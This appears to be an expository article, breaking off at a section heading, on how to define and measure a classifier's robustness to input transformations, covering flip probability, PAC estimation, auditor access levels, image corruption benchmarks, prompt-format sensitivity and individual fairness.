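# Auditing a classifier's robustness to input transformations: definitions and measurement

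## What a robustness audit measures

A robustness audit measures how often a classifier changes its answer when its input changes in a way that should make no difference. For example, Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, describe a classifier that approves or denies medical insurance based on age, income and health. Suppose it approves an otherwise qualified applicant only if the yearly income on the form is at least 30,000 euros. An applicant who rounds her income to 29,990 euros instead of 30,010 would be denied, even though 20 euros a year can hardly bear on whether to insure her.

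A classifier is a function h that assigns each input x one of a fixed set of labels, here "approve" and "deny". A transformation t changes x into another input, t(x). It might lower an applicant's income by twenty euros, rotate a photograph, add noise to a recording or reword a question. A flip occurs when h gives x and t(x) different labels. The input distribution is the probability distribution from which the auditor draws inputs. For example, it might give equal weight to each of last year's applicants. The transformation distribution is the probability distribution from which the auditor draws transformations, and it may depend on the input.

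### Why one reversal settles little

The applicant at 30,010 euros shows that a flip exists. This is a weak finding, because any classifier that uses both labels must switch between them somewhere, as an income rule does at its cut-off. A robustness audit needs to measure how many people are so close to the switch that a trivial change would alter their label.

Let the transformation add or subtract 20 euros, each with probability one half. An applicant with an income from 29,980 to 30,019 euros flips under exactly one of the two changes. For that applicant the per-input flip probability, written p(x), is therefore 1/2. For everybody else it is 0. Averaging p(x) over the input distribution gives the flip probability:

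μ(h) = Pr[ h(x) ≠ h(t(x)) ]

Here x comes from the input distribution and t from the transformation distribution. If 1% of an insurer's applicants fall inside the band, the flip probability is 0.5%. If a second insurer uses the same classifier, but 20% of its applicants fall inside the band because many earn a minimum wage close to the cut-off, the flip probability is 10%. Changing the transformation distribution also matters. If the change in income is 2,000 euros instead of 20 for the first insurer, the band becomes a hundred times as wide, and the flip probability will almost certainly rise.

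Robustness is a distributional property because its value depends on the distributions of inputs and transformations as well as on the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, define a property of a model as a function that takes the model and the data distribution and returns a real number. For robustness, they add the set of perturbations as a further argument. The notation μ(h) is therefore shorthand for μ(h, D, T), where D is the input distribution and T is the transformation distribution. A robustness figure has no definite meaning unless D and T are specified.

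It also follows that an auditor cannot estimate the flip probability, μ(h), from one example. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) makes this point about a related quantity, the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. That gap is defined by expectations, so a single query is not enough to estimate it. The flip probability is also an expectation, taken over pairs of an input and its transformed copy. An auditor who finds one pair that flips can conclude that μ(h) is above zero, at least if the inputs are discrete, but learns almost nothing from one pair that does not flip.

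A system can be largely robust to one transformation and not at all robust to another. In *Testing software for non-discrimination*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025) sent 7,680 queries to an Italian website that compares car insurance, and then compared driver profiles that differed in a single field. Because the site returns prices rather than labels, they counted how often the cheapest quotes for two profiles were within five euros of each other. This was true for 98% of the identical pairs they sent as a control, 89% of the pairs that differed only in gender, and 0% of the pairs in which the birthplace changed from Milan to Morocco.

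The choice of profiles also affected the percentages in that audit. Its ten fields allow exactly 7,680 combinations of values, and the queries seem to have covered each combination once. A widowed jobseeker with a Master's degree and the worst risk class therefore counts as much as a typical driver in Milan. The percentages would describe Italian motorists only if motorists were spread evenly over these combinations, which they are not. Transformations raise the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) points out that robustness figures of this kind usually rest on a perturbation distribution fixed in advance, while the actual distribution may be unknown.

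A classifier's accuracy does not show how robust it is, because many of its decisions can change while its accuracy stays nearly the same. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, asked seven language models to classify rows of tables, then sent the same rows in another format, such as sentences or a list instead of an array of values. Changing the format altered between 12% and 21% of the decisions. Across their rewrites of the table, however, the average score (Macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight) moved by less than one point for some models and by at most 7 for others. The flips fell on borderline rows, where the models were right about as often as wrong, so the errors that a rewrite introduced largely cancelled those it removed. A classifier can also be robust but useless, as when it denies every applicant and so has a flip probability of zero.

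Zhang and colleagues also report that roughly a third or more of the rows flipped under at least one of six rewrites. This is a worst-case flip rate, the share of inputs that at least one allowed transformation flips, and it is naturally higher than the average flip rate across the rewrites.

### What the auditor can see

A query is one input that the auditor sends to the classifier, together with the answer it returns, so checking one pair for a flip takes two queries. How much else an auditor can see varies widely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual levels. Black-box access allows only queries. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability behind a label. White-box access opens the whole model: its weights (the numbers set by training), its intermediate computations, and its gradients,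 which show how the output responds to small changes. Outside-the-box access covers material about the system, such as source code, training data and the developer's own test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that white-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access, and that outside-the-box access is separate from all three.

Black-box access is enough, at least in principle, to estimate the flip probability, because the definition uses only h(x) and h(t(x)), and queries return both. The method is the same whether h is a short list of rules or a neural network with billions of weights. With the insurance classifier, an auditor with white-box access could read the 30,000-euro cut-off from the rule, while an auditor with black-box access would have to find it by trying incomes, but may not need it to estimate the flip probability.

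Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when more is necessary. Casper and colleagues object that the auditor's choice of inputs biases the results, and that black-box methods are unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss. Their objection is strongest when the audit tests whether any allowed transformation causes a flip, since gradients can guide that search. It is weaker when the audit measures an average over random draws, which very rare failures hardly affect.

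Some experimental evidence supports this. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, then trained other neural networks to estimate each classifier's gap between two groups. They varied the number of queries, the size of the estimating network and the depth of access to the classifier's internals. More queries and larger estimating networks improved the estimates more than deeper access did. The flip probability is a similar kind of average, so the same pattern would probably apply, but they did not test it, and their classifiers took only five input features.

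In a second experiment from the same study, the developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, and access to the internals was decisive in catching the substitution. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. So the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice seems too strong. They match if the same function answers the auditor and handles real applications, and queries alone may not establish that. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders who examine the most advanced AI systems often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

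### Estimating, verifying and improving

An auditor can either estimate the flip probability, reporting a number with an error bar, or verify it, reporting only whether it is below some threshold θ. If a regulator tolerated a flip probability of at most 5%, the first insurer above would pass at 0.5% and the second would fail at 10%.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, define the guarantee that a sampling-based verifier can provide. The auditor wants to know whether the true probability p is at most a threshold θ. If it is, the procedure returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If p exceeds θ + η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ. If p is between θ and θ + η, it may return either answer. Some gap is unavoidable because reliably distinguishing 5% from 5.0001% would take an impractical number of samples.

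Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu call estimation the harder of the two problems. It is at least as hard as verification, because anyone with a sufficiently precise estimate can verify the property by comparing that estimate with θ. However, this can take far more samples than a yes-or-no answer needs. For a threshold of 10%, a gap of 0.1 percentage points and a δ of 1%, Baluta and colleagues calculate, with a rather generous formula, that verifying the property through an estimate takes over 55 million samples. Their own procedure uses coarser tests where it can. If 40 of the first 50 pairs flip, an auditor can reject a claim of "at most 10%" without testing millions more.

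Verification requires someone to supply the threshold θ. Ajarra and Basu remark that a valid threshold is hard to fix in advance without knowing the social setting and the application, and legal language such as the "appropriate level" of robustness in the European Union's AI Act does not specify one. A "yes" also does not distinguish a classifier at 9.9% from one at 0.01%. An estimate lets an insurer, a regulator and a customer each apply their own threshold.

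An audit evaluates the classifier h without changing it. A developer who wants a more robust classifier might add transformed inputs to the training data, as Zhang and colleagues suggest for tables, or train the model on inputs designed to fool it, but either technique replaces h with another function. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish auditing from both improving robustness and testing. A test produces evidence, such as an estimated flip probability, and an audit judges whether that evidence supports a robustness claim, which is a statement that a named system keeps a stated behaviour under stated transformations to a stated degree. They stress that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another.

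### The guarantee

The auditor's problem can now be put in symbols. Given a limited number of queries to h, produce an estimate m such that

Pr[ |m − μ(h)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu require this guarantee, which they call PAC, short for "probably approximately correct". *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) sets the same target for a measure of fairness in language models and explicitly limits the auditor to T queries, with the aim of using as few as possible.

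The tolerance ε is the largest error the auditor accepts in the estimate of μ(h), expressed in the same units as μ(h). With ε = 0.02 and an estimate of 10%, the auditor reports a flip probability between 8% and 12%. This tolerance is small enough to distinguish the second insurer from the first, but far too coarse to determine whether a flip occurs once in a thousand cases or once in a million.

The "probably" refers to the failure probability δ, which bounds the chance that an audit misses by more than ε. An audit can miss because the auditor draws inputs and transformations at random, and an unlucky draw might contain far too many applicants from the band around the cut-off. With δ = 0.05, if the whole procedure were repeated many times on the same classifier, at most one audit in twenty would miss by more than ε. Because δ describes the procedure as a whole, a reader cannot tell from a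 single report whether its draw was unlucky. Lowering ε or δ requires more queries.

Neither quantity accounts for the error from a badly chosen D or T. An auditor who samples from last year's applicants gets a valid guarantee about those applicants. If the insurer has since moved into a poorer region, the flip probability among current applicants may be far outside the interval from 8% to 12%.

### Which way the number runs

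From here on, a lower flip probability means a more robust classifier. The literature is not consistent on this. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu define "robustness" as the flip probability itself, so a classifier with a "robustness" of 0.10 is less robust in the ordinary sense than one with 0.005. Later in the same paper, they give a formula for this "robustness" that increases as the flip probability falls. For labels −1 and +1, the formula computes the average of h(x)h(y) over an input x and its noisy copy y. This average is the noise stability, which equals 1 minus twice the flip probability. At a flip probability of 10%, the definition gives 0.1 and the formula gives 0.8.

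A reader can check a paper's scoring convention by working out what score it would give a classifier that denies everyone. That classifier's output never changes, so a score of 0 means that lower scores indicate greater robustness, and a score of 1 means that higher scores do.

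## Choosing the transformations and how they are drawn

An auditor who reports a flip probability has to choose the transformation distribution, T. This means choosing the set of allowed transformations, such as every change of up to 20 euros in an applicant's yearly income, and the probability of each one. The probabilities are needed to compute an average, but not to answer a worst-case question, such as whether any change of up to 20 euros reverses a decision.

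For the applicant whose income is 10 euros above the insurer's cut-off, the per-input flip probability, p(x), is 1/2 if the auditor adds or subtracts exactly 20 euros with equal probability. If the auditor instead draws the change uniformly from between −20 and +20 euros, p(x) is 1/4. The worst-case result is the same under both schemes, because each allows a change that flips her decision.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines average-case and worst-case measures of robustness for images. The average-case measure draws corruptions from a distribution meant to approximate how often each one occurs in the real world. The worst-case measure limits the size of the change instead of using such a distribution.

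The range of settings being tested need not match the distribution used to draw them. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov et al., 2024) uses random draws of a transformation to prove that an image classifier keeps its label for every setting within a range. For brightness, the range runs from −0.4 to 0.4, while the draws come from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the listed spread of 0.3 is a standard deviation, about 18% of the draws fall outside the range.

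### The main families

For tables of yes-or-no features, the usual transformation flips each feature independently with probability q. With 20 features and q = 5%, one feature changes on average, but 36% of the draws change no features. Those draws cannot change the prediction, so they lower the flip probability. Independent flips also produce impossible rows, such as an applicant who is both retired and under 18, and a strange prediction for such a row is hardly a fault.

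Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to each feature or pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a chosen standard deviation, σ. In a table, one σ rarely suits every column, because noise of about 20 barely changes an income in euros but drastically changes an age in years. Ajarra and colleagues give bit flips and Gaussian noise as their two examples of how an auditor might perturb an input.

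Blur has a radius, and fog or snow has a strength. The strength does not fully determine the result, because two fogs of equal density can hide different parts of a photograph. Rotation has an angle, and translation has a distance in pixels. Rotating an image by 10 degrees leaves empty corners that the software has to fill, and moves most pixels to positions between grid points, so the software also has to interpolate new values. A rotation test therefore partly measures the classifier's sensitivity to interpolation.

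Text has no natural counterpart to an angle or a radius, so the auditor chooses a kind of edit and where to apply it. The catalogue in *perturber*, a software tool from IBM (Tran, 2026), has 68 edits in 11 families, including typos, changes of case, extra spaces, altered date formats and full paraphrases. The order of edits matters because capitalising each word and then merging the words turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different string. Tran also points out that researchers who each write their own version of an edit introduce small differences, so their robustness figures are not directly comparable. An audit report should therefore include the code, or at least the exact rule, the order and the random seed.

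### When the correct label survives

The flip probability counts every change of label, including correct ones. A flip is a fault only if the correct label for t(x) is the same as for x. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. If an auditor samples the ten digits equally often and rotates each image by 180 degrees, a classifier that labels every image correctly will flip on every 6 and every 9, so its flip probability will be at least 20%. A classifier with a flip probability of zero on this test would mislabel either the original or the rotated version of every 6 and 9.

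Limiting the rotation to 30 degrees either way keeps a 6 from turning into a 9. There is no exact angle at which a 6 becomes a 9, so someone has to choose the limit. The safe range also depends on the input and the task. A 0 or an 8 is still the same digit after a half-turn. Mirroring an image doesn't change whether it shows a cat, but it does change which turn a "no left turn" sign prohibits.

With text, it helps to check separately whether an edit preserves the meaning and whether it preserves the label, a distinction made in the survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021). Changing the film's name in a review changes the meaning but not how favourable the review is. Edits that preserve the meaning but change the label are more troublesome. *NLP Verification* (2024) gives the example of a question about a computer with emotions that ends "does that make you a computer or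 an actual human?" A rewording replaced "you" with "it". Both annotators rated the two versions as highly similar in meaning but gave them different labels, presumably because only the original is about whether the listener is human.

Such failures are common. In the same work, roughly 85% to 88% of rule-based rewordings kept the label. If the other 12% to 15% change the correct label, a perfect classifier would have a flip probability of 12% to 15% on these rewordings, and an auditor who found 13% would have no evidence of a fault. Some edits do far worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) describes a study in which 20 people read sentences altered by the riskier word-level edits, and 49% of those sentences no longer made sense.

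Bad rewordings also seem to be more common among the flips. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym replaced a word. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences, but only 71% of the sentences on which the substitution changed the model's prediction. The second group had already been edited somewhat and read a little less naturally, which may explain part of the gap.

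Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 rewordings and finds 100 flips, and that those two percentages apply. The correct label stayed the same in 71 of the 100 flips and 765 of the 900 other pairs, so 836 rewordings are valid. The flip probability among valid rewordings is 71 out of 836, or 8.5%, instead of 10%. This correction requires human judgements on both groups, but the auditor can check a random sample of each instead of all 1,000 pairs.

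Human judgements are slow, so Tran used a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning. It accepted every formatting edit and 74% of word-level edits, but only 15% of control edits designed to change the content. The model therefore distinguishes the groups reasonably well, but its acceptance of a single pair doesn't prove that the meaning is the same. For example, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

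For the medical insurer, neither an annotator nor a language model can settle whether the correct label changes, because the dispute is about what the decision should depend on. The insurer could say that its policy sets a minimum income of 30,000 euros, so "deny" is the correct label at 29,990 and the classifier is right to change its output. A regulator could answer that the audit is meant to find exactly this kind of sharp cut-off. The auditor has to state which view they used to choose the transformations.

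### How the draw changes the result

Even when everyone agrees on the set of transformations, the way the auditor samples from it can determine the answer. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. Suppose the auditor allows any change whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most r, and draws uniformly from this ball. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so

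Pr[ length ≤ s·r ] = s^d, for s between 0 and 1.

If an audit draws changes uniformly from a ball of radius r in a high-dimensional input space, nearly all of them have a length close to r, so the audit tests almost no small changes. The chance that a draw is shorter than 0.99r is 98% in two dimensions, but about 4 in 100 trillion in 3,072 dimensions.

The auditor could instead draw the length uniformly between 0 and r and pick a random direction. Both schemes cover the same ball, but they can give very different values of p(x). If an image's label flips exactly when the change is longer than 0.9r, its p(x) is almost 100% under uniform draws from the ball and 10% when the length is uniform. If the label flips exactly when the change is shorter than 0.5r, p(x) is practically zero under uniform draws from the ball and 50% when the length is uniform.

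Gaussian noise behaves like the uniform ball. Each pixel's most likely change is zero, yet the length of the whole change is close to σ√d, about 55σ for these images, and 95% of draws lie within 1.4σ of that length. An auditor who wants to know about small changes has to draw them on purpose, and should preferably report each noise level separately. Owotogbe and colleagues give an example of a robustness claim in this form, in which an image classifier maintains a minimum accuracy under Gaussian noise of a stated severity.

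### Image corruptions since ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019, and it became the model for later tests of this kind. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for object recognition. The types cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 corrupted versions of the validation set.

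The mean corruption error (mCE) is based on error rates, not on how often predictions flip. For each corruption type, it divides the sum of a network's error rates over the five severities by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, an older network, and then averages these ratios over the 15 types. ResNet-50, a stronger network, had an mCE of 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, but only 55% as many on clean images.

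Although Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the corruptions to reflect real-world frequency, this average gives all 15 types the same weight. Frosted-glass blur counts as much as JPEG compression, which affects a large share of the photographs on the internet. ResNet-50 averages about 69 over the four weather corruptions and 82 over the three kinds of noise, so an auditor of roadside cameras and an auditor of night-time photography could reach quite different figures for the same network. The result also depends on which types are included. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) objects that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations.

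More recent work tests vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven on-or-off changes such as mirroring, 133 settings in total. The table gives the average loss of accuracy for nine of the models on 869 questions from MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the images. The last column is an assessment of which questions might have a different correct answer after the change.

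| Change to the image | Loss of accuracy (points) | Questions whose correct answer may change |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | Hardly any |
| Severe darkening | 1.6 | Hardly any |
| Conversion to grey | 3.2 | About colour |
| Left-right mirroring | 6.9 | About left and right |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | Hardly any |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | About colour |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 | About above and below |

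The mild glass blur does more damage than the severe darkening, although the darkened picture would look more degraded to a person. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from severe resampling, which changes an image's resolution and interpolates the pixels. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models tolerate changes in light and colour but not in spatial structure, and that how severe a change looks is a poor guide to how difficult it is for the models.

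The figures for mirroring and inversion are harder to interpret. Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and the answer key fixed under every change, so a model that correctly names the colour of a car in a colour-inverted image is marked wrong. Some of the 10.1 points may therefore come from correct answers marked wrong. The glass blur does not have this problem, so it is better evidence for their conclusion.

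Saxena and colleagues also count how often a corruption does more harm at a lower severity than at a higher one. Each image received only one random draw per setting, so a different draw could have produced a different order, and a difference of one question is enough to count as a reversal. They argue that fixing the draw rules out sampling variance, but it only makes the result repeatable. The glass blur pattern is more convincing because it holds on average across nine models and on a second set of questions.

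At low severity, most of the 42 corruptions (64% to 90%, depending on the model) lowered a model's MMBench score by at most one point. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) also found vision-language models fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain so many of them. If that explanation is right, a test made up of familiar corruptions will tend to overstate a model's robustness.

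### Prompt formats

For language models, the most studied transformation is a change in the layout of the prompt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the best-known early result, in which Sclar and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, differed by up to 76 points between formats. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4.

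Test prompts often show a model several solved examples before the real question. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied only the character between those examples, using 30 punctuation marks and symbols. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best and worst characters gave scores 18 to 29 points apart for three small models. Larger size did not help much. On another test, the scores of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters varied more than those of one with 8 billion.

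GPT-4o's accuracy was 78.6% with "@" as the separator and 33.0% with "?", a difference of nearly 46 points. The average over all 30 characters was 69.3%, only about 9 points below the best. The range describes the worst case over the set, while the average assumes that each character is equally likely. Someone who picks a separator without much thought will usually lose far less than 46 points.

Part of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions to four models in five formats and collected 140,000 answers. The average gap between the best and worst format ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B to 76.3 for Phi-4. When the prompt asked for an answer in JSON, a structured data format, Phi-4 usually wrapped it in extra markup, and the scoring program could extract an answer in only 2.8% of cases. Mehta also capped every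 response at 24 tokens (short pieces of text), which probably cut off many answers in the format that asked for reasoning first.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, go further and argue that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under the conventional scoring rule and 0.5 points when another language model judged the answers.

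Hua and colleagues' human annotations show less stability than their averages. For 27% of the questions that people checked, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right. That puts the worst-case flip rate at 27% or more, which is substantial, although Hua and colleagues treat the remaining 73% as a sign of stability. The averages stay level because gains and losses cancel, as they did for reformatted tables. When Tran swapped easily confused words, accuracy also hardly moved, even though about fifty answers changed on each model.

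So rigid scoring seems to explain many of the most extreme gaps, but not all of the instability. Su, Hua, Mehta and their colleagues worked mainly with models released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, and stronger models may do better. But *Brittlebench* (2026), which also covers frontier models, finds that prompt wording affects results across model sizes and reasoning settings. According to Tran's summary of that work, a single edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

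An auditor also has to decide whether the format belongs to the input or to the classifier. In a deployed service, the company usually writes the instructions, the solved examples and the separators, and the user supplies only the question. A different template then makes a different classifier h, while the user's typos, capitalization and word choice are changes to x. The spread across templates matters to the company when it picks one, but it is not the flip probability of the deployed service.

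*Confidently Wrong* (2026) shows how much the company's part can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 eligibility cases correctly with a plain prompt, but only 44 after the experimenters added instructions on how to handle exemptions. The preprint promotes a competing rule engine and has withdrawn one of its earlier findings, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The experiment also compares two classifiers, one for each prompt, and a user of either would never see the other.

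### Changing only a protected attribute

If the transformation changes only a protected attribute, such as age or gender, the flip probability measures individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. Ajarra and colleagues define individual fairness with the same formula as robustness, changing only which inputs count as neighbours. In their insurance example, changing an applicant's age from elderly to young makes approval more likely, so the classifier violates individual fairness.

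The set of transformations and the distribution over them are separate choices here too. Ajarra and colleagues also describe a stricter definition, which requires the outputs to be close for every pair of sufficiently similar people. This is a worst-case condition, so it needs no distribution. An attribute with two values allows only one swap, so p(x) is either 0 or 1 and there is nothing to draw. Birthplace has many values, and the auditor must decide how often to try each. In their audit of car insurance quotes, Rondina and colleagues reported the change from Milan to Morocco by itself, whereas an average over every birthplace would have mixed that result with many others.

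When a transformation changes a person's age, whether the label should stay the same can be a legal or moral question. Whether a medical insurer may treat a 70-year-old differently from a 30-year-old depends on the law and on one's view of insurance, so an annotator can't determine the answer from the form alone.

A flip probability of zero does not show that the classifier is fair either. Suppose the classifier ignores the age field but denies everyone who receives a pension. Changing only the age never changes the decision, yet the classifier rejects most elderly applicants. If the auditor changes the pension along with the age, the decision flips, but the test no longer isolates the effect of age. Comparing the approval rates of elderly and young applicants would reveal the difference. Ajarra and colleagues treat this comparison separately, as group fairness.

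## Deciding when an output has changed

The flip probability compares a classifier's label for a transformed input with its label for the original. An auditor could instead compare the label for the transformed input with the correct label for either the original or the transformed input. These two correct labels can differ, since a transformation can change the right answer. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, classify existing definitions by which of these three labels they use for comparison.

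Write c(x) for the correct label of x. Diochnos and colleagues state the definitions in worst-case form, asking whether any input close to x meets a condition. For a randomly drawn transformation t, the same conditions give three probabilities:

- Prediction change: Pr[ h(t(x)) ≠ h(x) ]
- Corrupted instance: Pr[ h(t(x)) ≠ c(x) ]
- Error region: Pr[ h(t(x)) ≠ c(t(x)) ]

Prediction change is the flip probability, the probability that the classifier gives different outputs for x and t(x). The corrupted-instance definition treats t(x) as a damaged copy of x, for which the classifier should still predict the label of x. The error-region definition measures how often t(x) falls in the set of inputs that the classifier mislabels.

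Suppose an auditor turns four images of handwritten digits upside down. The last three columns show which definitions count a failure.

| Digit | Correct label, before and after | Classifier's label, before and after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | No | No | No |
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 7, 1 | Yes | No | No |
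| 6 | 6, 9 | 6, 9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failure rate | | | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The definitions agree about the 8 and the 0. The classifier misreads the upright 1 as a 7 but reads it correctly upside down. Turning the 1 upside down therefore corrects an error, yet it raises the flip probability as much as turning the 0 does. The 6 becomes a 9 and the classifier reads both correctly, but only the error-region definition counts the change in output as correct.

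All three figures are equal if no transformation changes the correct label and the classifier labels every original correctly. If no transformation changes the correct label but the classifier gets some originals wrong, the corrupted-instance and error-region figures are still equal, and both are the error rate on transformed inputs.

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error region as the default definition because under it, a classifier that is always right has no failures. It requires the most work from an auditor, since someone has to label every transformed input. The corrupted-instance figure requires only the labels of the original inputs, which a test set usually includes. The flip probability requires no correct labels, so an auditor can measure it on old insurance applications without deciding who should have been approved.

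### Stability beside accuracy

A classifier that labels every image "8" has a flip probability of zero, but if the ten digits are equally common and the auditor applies only small rotations, its corrupted-instance and error-region figures are both 90%. An audit that reports flip probability therefore needs to report accuracy too.

For transformations that preserve the correct label, there is a simple relation between the two. Let e be the error rate on the originals and e′ the error rate on the transformed inputs. Whenever the classifier flips, at least one of its two answers is wrong, because two different labels cannot both be correct. The error rate also cannot change by more than the share of inputs that flip. Therefore

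|e − e′| ≤ μ(h) ≤ e + e′

If a classifier's error rate is 10% on both the original and the transformed inputs, the flip probability can be anything from 0 to 20%, depending on how many of its mistakes are the same on both.

Accuracy on the originals and the flip probability can also both miss a failure. In an experiment by Diochnos and colleagues, each input had 100 yes-or-no features, drawn at random. For one group of tasks, the correct answer was "yes" only if 20 particular features were all present. The learning algorithm almost always returned a rule that required all 100. Both rules answer "no" to nearly every random input, so the learned rule's average error rate was below 1 in 10,000.

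An attacker has to switch on every missing feature, about 50 on average, to flip the learned rule's answer. Making that answer wrong only requires switching on the missing features among the 20 that matter, about 10 on average, because the correct answer then becomes "yes" while the rule still answers "no". The rule therefore seems five times as robust under the prediction-change definition as under the error-region definition, since its answer stays the same when it should change. The corrupted-instance definition also misses this error.

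### Measures of self-agreement

Hendrycks and Dietterich built two tests, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-C compares a network's answers with the true label of the original photograph, while ImageNet-P compares the network's answers with each other. ImageNet-P turns each photograph into a sequence of more than 30 frames using one of ten kinds of gradual or slight change, such as sliding the picture sideways by one pixel per frame.

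For eight of the ten kinds of transformation, each frame modifies the previous one, and the metric counts how often neighbouring frames get different labels. For the two kinds of noise, the frames are separate noisy copies of the clean photograph, so the metric compares each copy's label with the clean photograph's label.

Comparing neighbouring frames can give a different result from comparing every frame with the original. Suppose a network labels the first 16 frames of a 31-frame sequence "cat" and the last 15 "dog". The label changes in only one of the 30 neighbouring pairs, or 3%, but half of the later frames disagree with the first. If the network instead labels a single frame in the middle "dog", the label changes in two neighbouring pairs, or 7%, but only 3% of the later frames disagree with the first. The neighbour comparison therefore gives more weight to brief flickers than to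 lasting changes. This makes sense for video, but an auditor who wants to know whether a photograph keeps its label after a 30-pixel shift should compare the original with the shifted version.

Hendrycks and Dietterich then divide each network's flip probability by AlexNet's and call the result the flip rate. This adjusts for some sequences being harder than others, but the flip rate is easy to mistake for the percentage of comparisons in which the label changes. ResNet-50 has a mean flip rate of 58.0%, while its label changes in 7.9% of comparisons.

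They also found that VGG networks do worse than ResNets on ImageNet-C but can be as stable or more so on ImageNet-P. This suggests that networks can rank differently depending on whether their outputs are compared with the true labels or with their own outputs on other versions of the image. However, the changes to the images are also milder in ImageNet-P, which may contribute to the difference in ranking.

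*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Richard Zhang, 2019) uses shift consistency, the probability that a network gives the same label to two random shifts of one image. Image networks are sensitive to shifts partly because they shrink the image as they process it. In Zhang's example, keeping the larger value in each successive pair of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one place, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang's remedy is to blur the values slightly before the network discards any.

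*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) compares an image with a shifted copy, rather than comparing two shifted copies. Suppose a network labels 90% of the shifts of a photograph "cat" and the other 10% "dog". Two random shifts get different labels with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. A random shift gets a different label from the unshifted photograph 10% of the time if the photograph is labeled "cat", and 90% of the time if it is labeled "dog". Comparing two shifts seems better when the framing of the original is arbitrary, and comparing with the original seems better when that is the version people submit.

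Both works report accuracy as well as consistency. This matters because a change that improves consistency can lower accuracy, as Zhang's results show. The blur improved both on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, it improved consistency and lowered accuracy somewhat when the training already included shifted images. For a VGG network, the strongest blur reduced disagreement between shifts from 3.4% to 1.2%, while the error rate on shifted images rose from 6.2% to 6.8%.

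These figures also give a minimum for the share of pairs that the network gets wrong both times. Before the blur, the error rates for the two shifts add up to 12.4%. A pair with exactly one error is a flip, so such pairs account for at most 3.4 points. At least 9 points therefore come from pairs with two errors, which the sum counts twice, so at least 4.5% of pairs are wrong both times. With the strongest blur, the same calculation gives at least 6.2%. The blur made the network's mistakes more stable as well as its correct answers, and shift consistency counts a pair as a success if both errors have the same label.

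### Changes in the score

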